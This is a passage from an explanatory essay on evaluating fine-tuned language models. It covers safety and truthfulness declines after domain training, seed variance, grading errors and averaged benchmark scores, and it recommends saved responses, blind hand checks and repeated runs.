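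The corrected results still show some real declines in safety and truthfulness. Medical training raised Gemma-2 2B's harmful compliance from 1.5% to 11.8% on average and lowered its TruthfulQA score from 53.1% to 46.2%. Across the two models that had refused most harmful prompts before training, compliance rose in 11 of 12 configurations. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because the six results for each model share one baseline measurement, and an unusually low baseline would make all six look worse. The third model, TinyLlama, had complied with every prompt before training, so its score couldn't show any further loss of safety.

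The repeated training runs also gave very different safety results. Paramkusham tried to protect safety by mixing conversations from a human-preference dataset into the training data. Three runs on Gemma-2 2B with financial data differed only in their random seed, yet harmful compliance was 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. A study with a single run could have reported that safety barely changed or that it collapsed.

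The study measures what the models learned about medicine or law by how well they predict held-out text. It doesn't report accuracy on medical or legal questions, so it can't show whether the training improved the models' answers enough to justify any loss in safety.

### Fourteen benchmarks and one average

In *AutoAdapt*, McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026) later tested specialized adapters on 14 benchmarks covering code, mathematics, medicine and other subjects. With the main way of dividing the topics, the specialized adapters scored 7.3 points lower on HumanEval than a single adapter did, and the other two versions of the method each scored 4.3 points lower. The team concludes that different kinds of coding benefit from shared training.

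The HumanEval drop was 12 problems, and the standard error of the difference could be as high as 5.5 points. All three versions were compared with the same baseline, so a lucky baseline run could explain why all three scored lower. On two other coding benchmarks, one of the three versions did slightly better than the baseline. By contrast, the 7.8-point drop on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was measured on 1,000 questions and would remain statistically significant after correcting for 14 tests.

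The team averages the 14 differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones, so HumanEval counts for much less than a benchmark with 1,000 questions. On this average, the main version is indistinguishable from the single adapter. The two still differ on individual benchmarks, as the MultiNLI loss and a gain of 6.3 points on PubMedQA show.

### A design that can support the claim

Researchers comparing gains and losses should choose their scorers before training, use the same versions for every row, and save every response. Paramkusham could correct the apostrophe error because the responses were still available. With saved responses, anyone who finds a similar fault later can rescore the old and new models together.

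In each family, someone should read a sample of accepted and rejected responses from before and after training, without knowing which version wrote them. Even a small sample can reveal large grading errors. About 85% of the responses that seemed to show harmful compliance after legal training were actually refusals, so a reader who checked 20 of them would probably have found about 17 mistakes. Measuring a grader's error rate precisely takes a larger sample. With 100 good responses, an estimated false negative rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

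If a study can include a second signal, it should be prone to different errors from the main one. A classifier that reads the whole response can check the results of a keyword search for refusals, and a judge can check those of a program that only counts words. If the two signals differ on the direction of a change, researchers should report both and examine the responses.

The team can measure how large a change appears when nothing has changed by evaluating the original model twice and treating the second run as a new method. It should also repeat the training, because scores can vary between training runs by much more than the error margins calculated from a single model.

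The results table can then give each family its own row with the change, its margin of error, the number of questions and the result of the hand check. Any average belongs below those rows, with its weights stated. In the HumanEval example, the paired result would read "6.1 points, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 11.4", and a reader could compare that with an equally specific result for chat.
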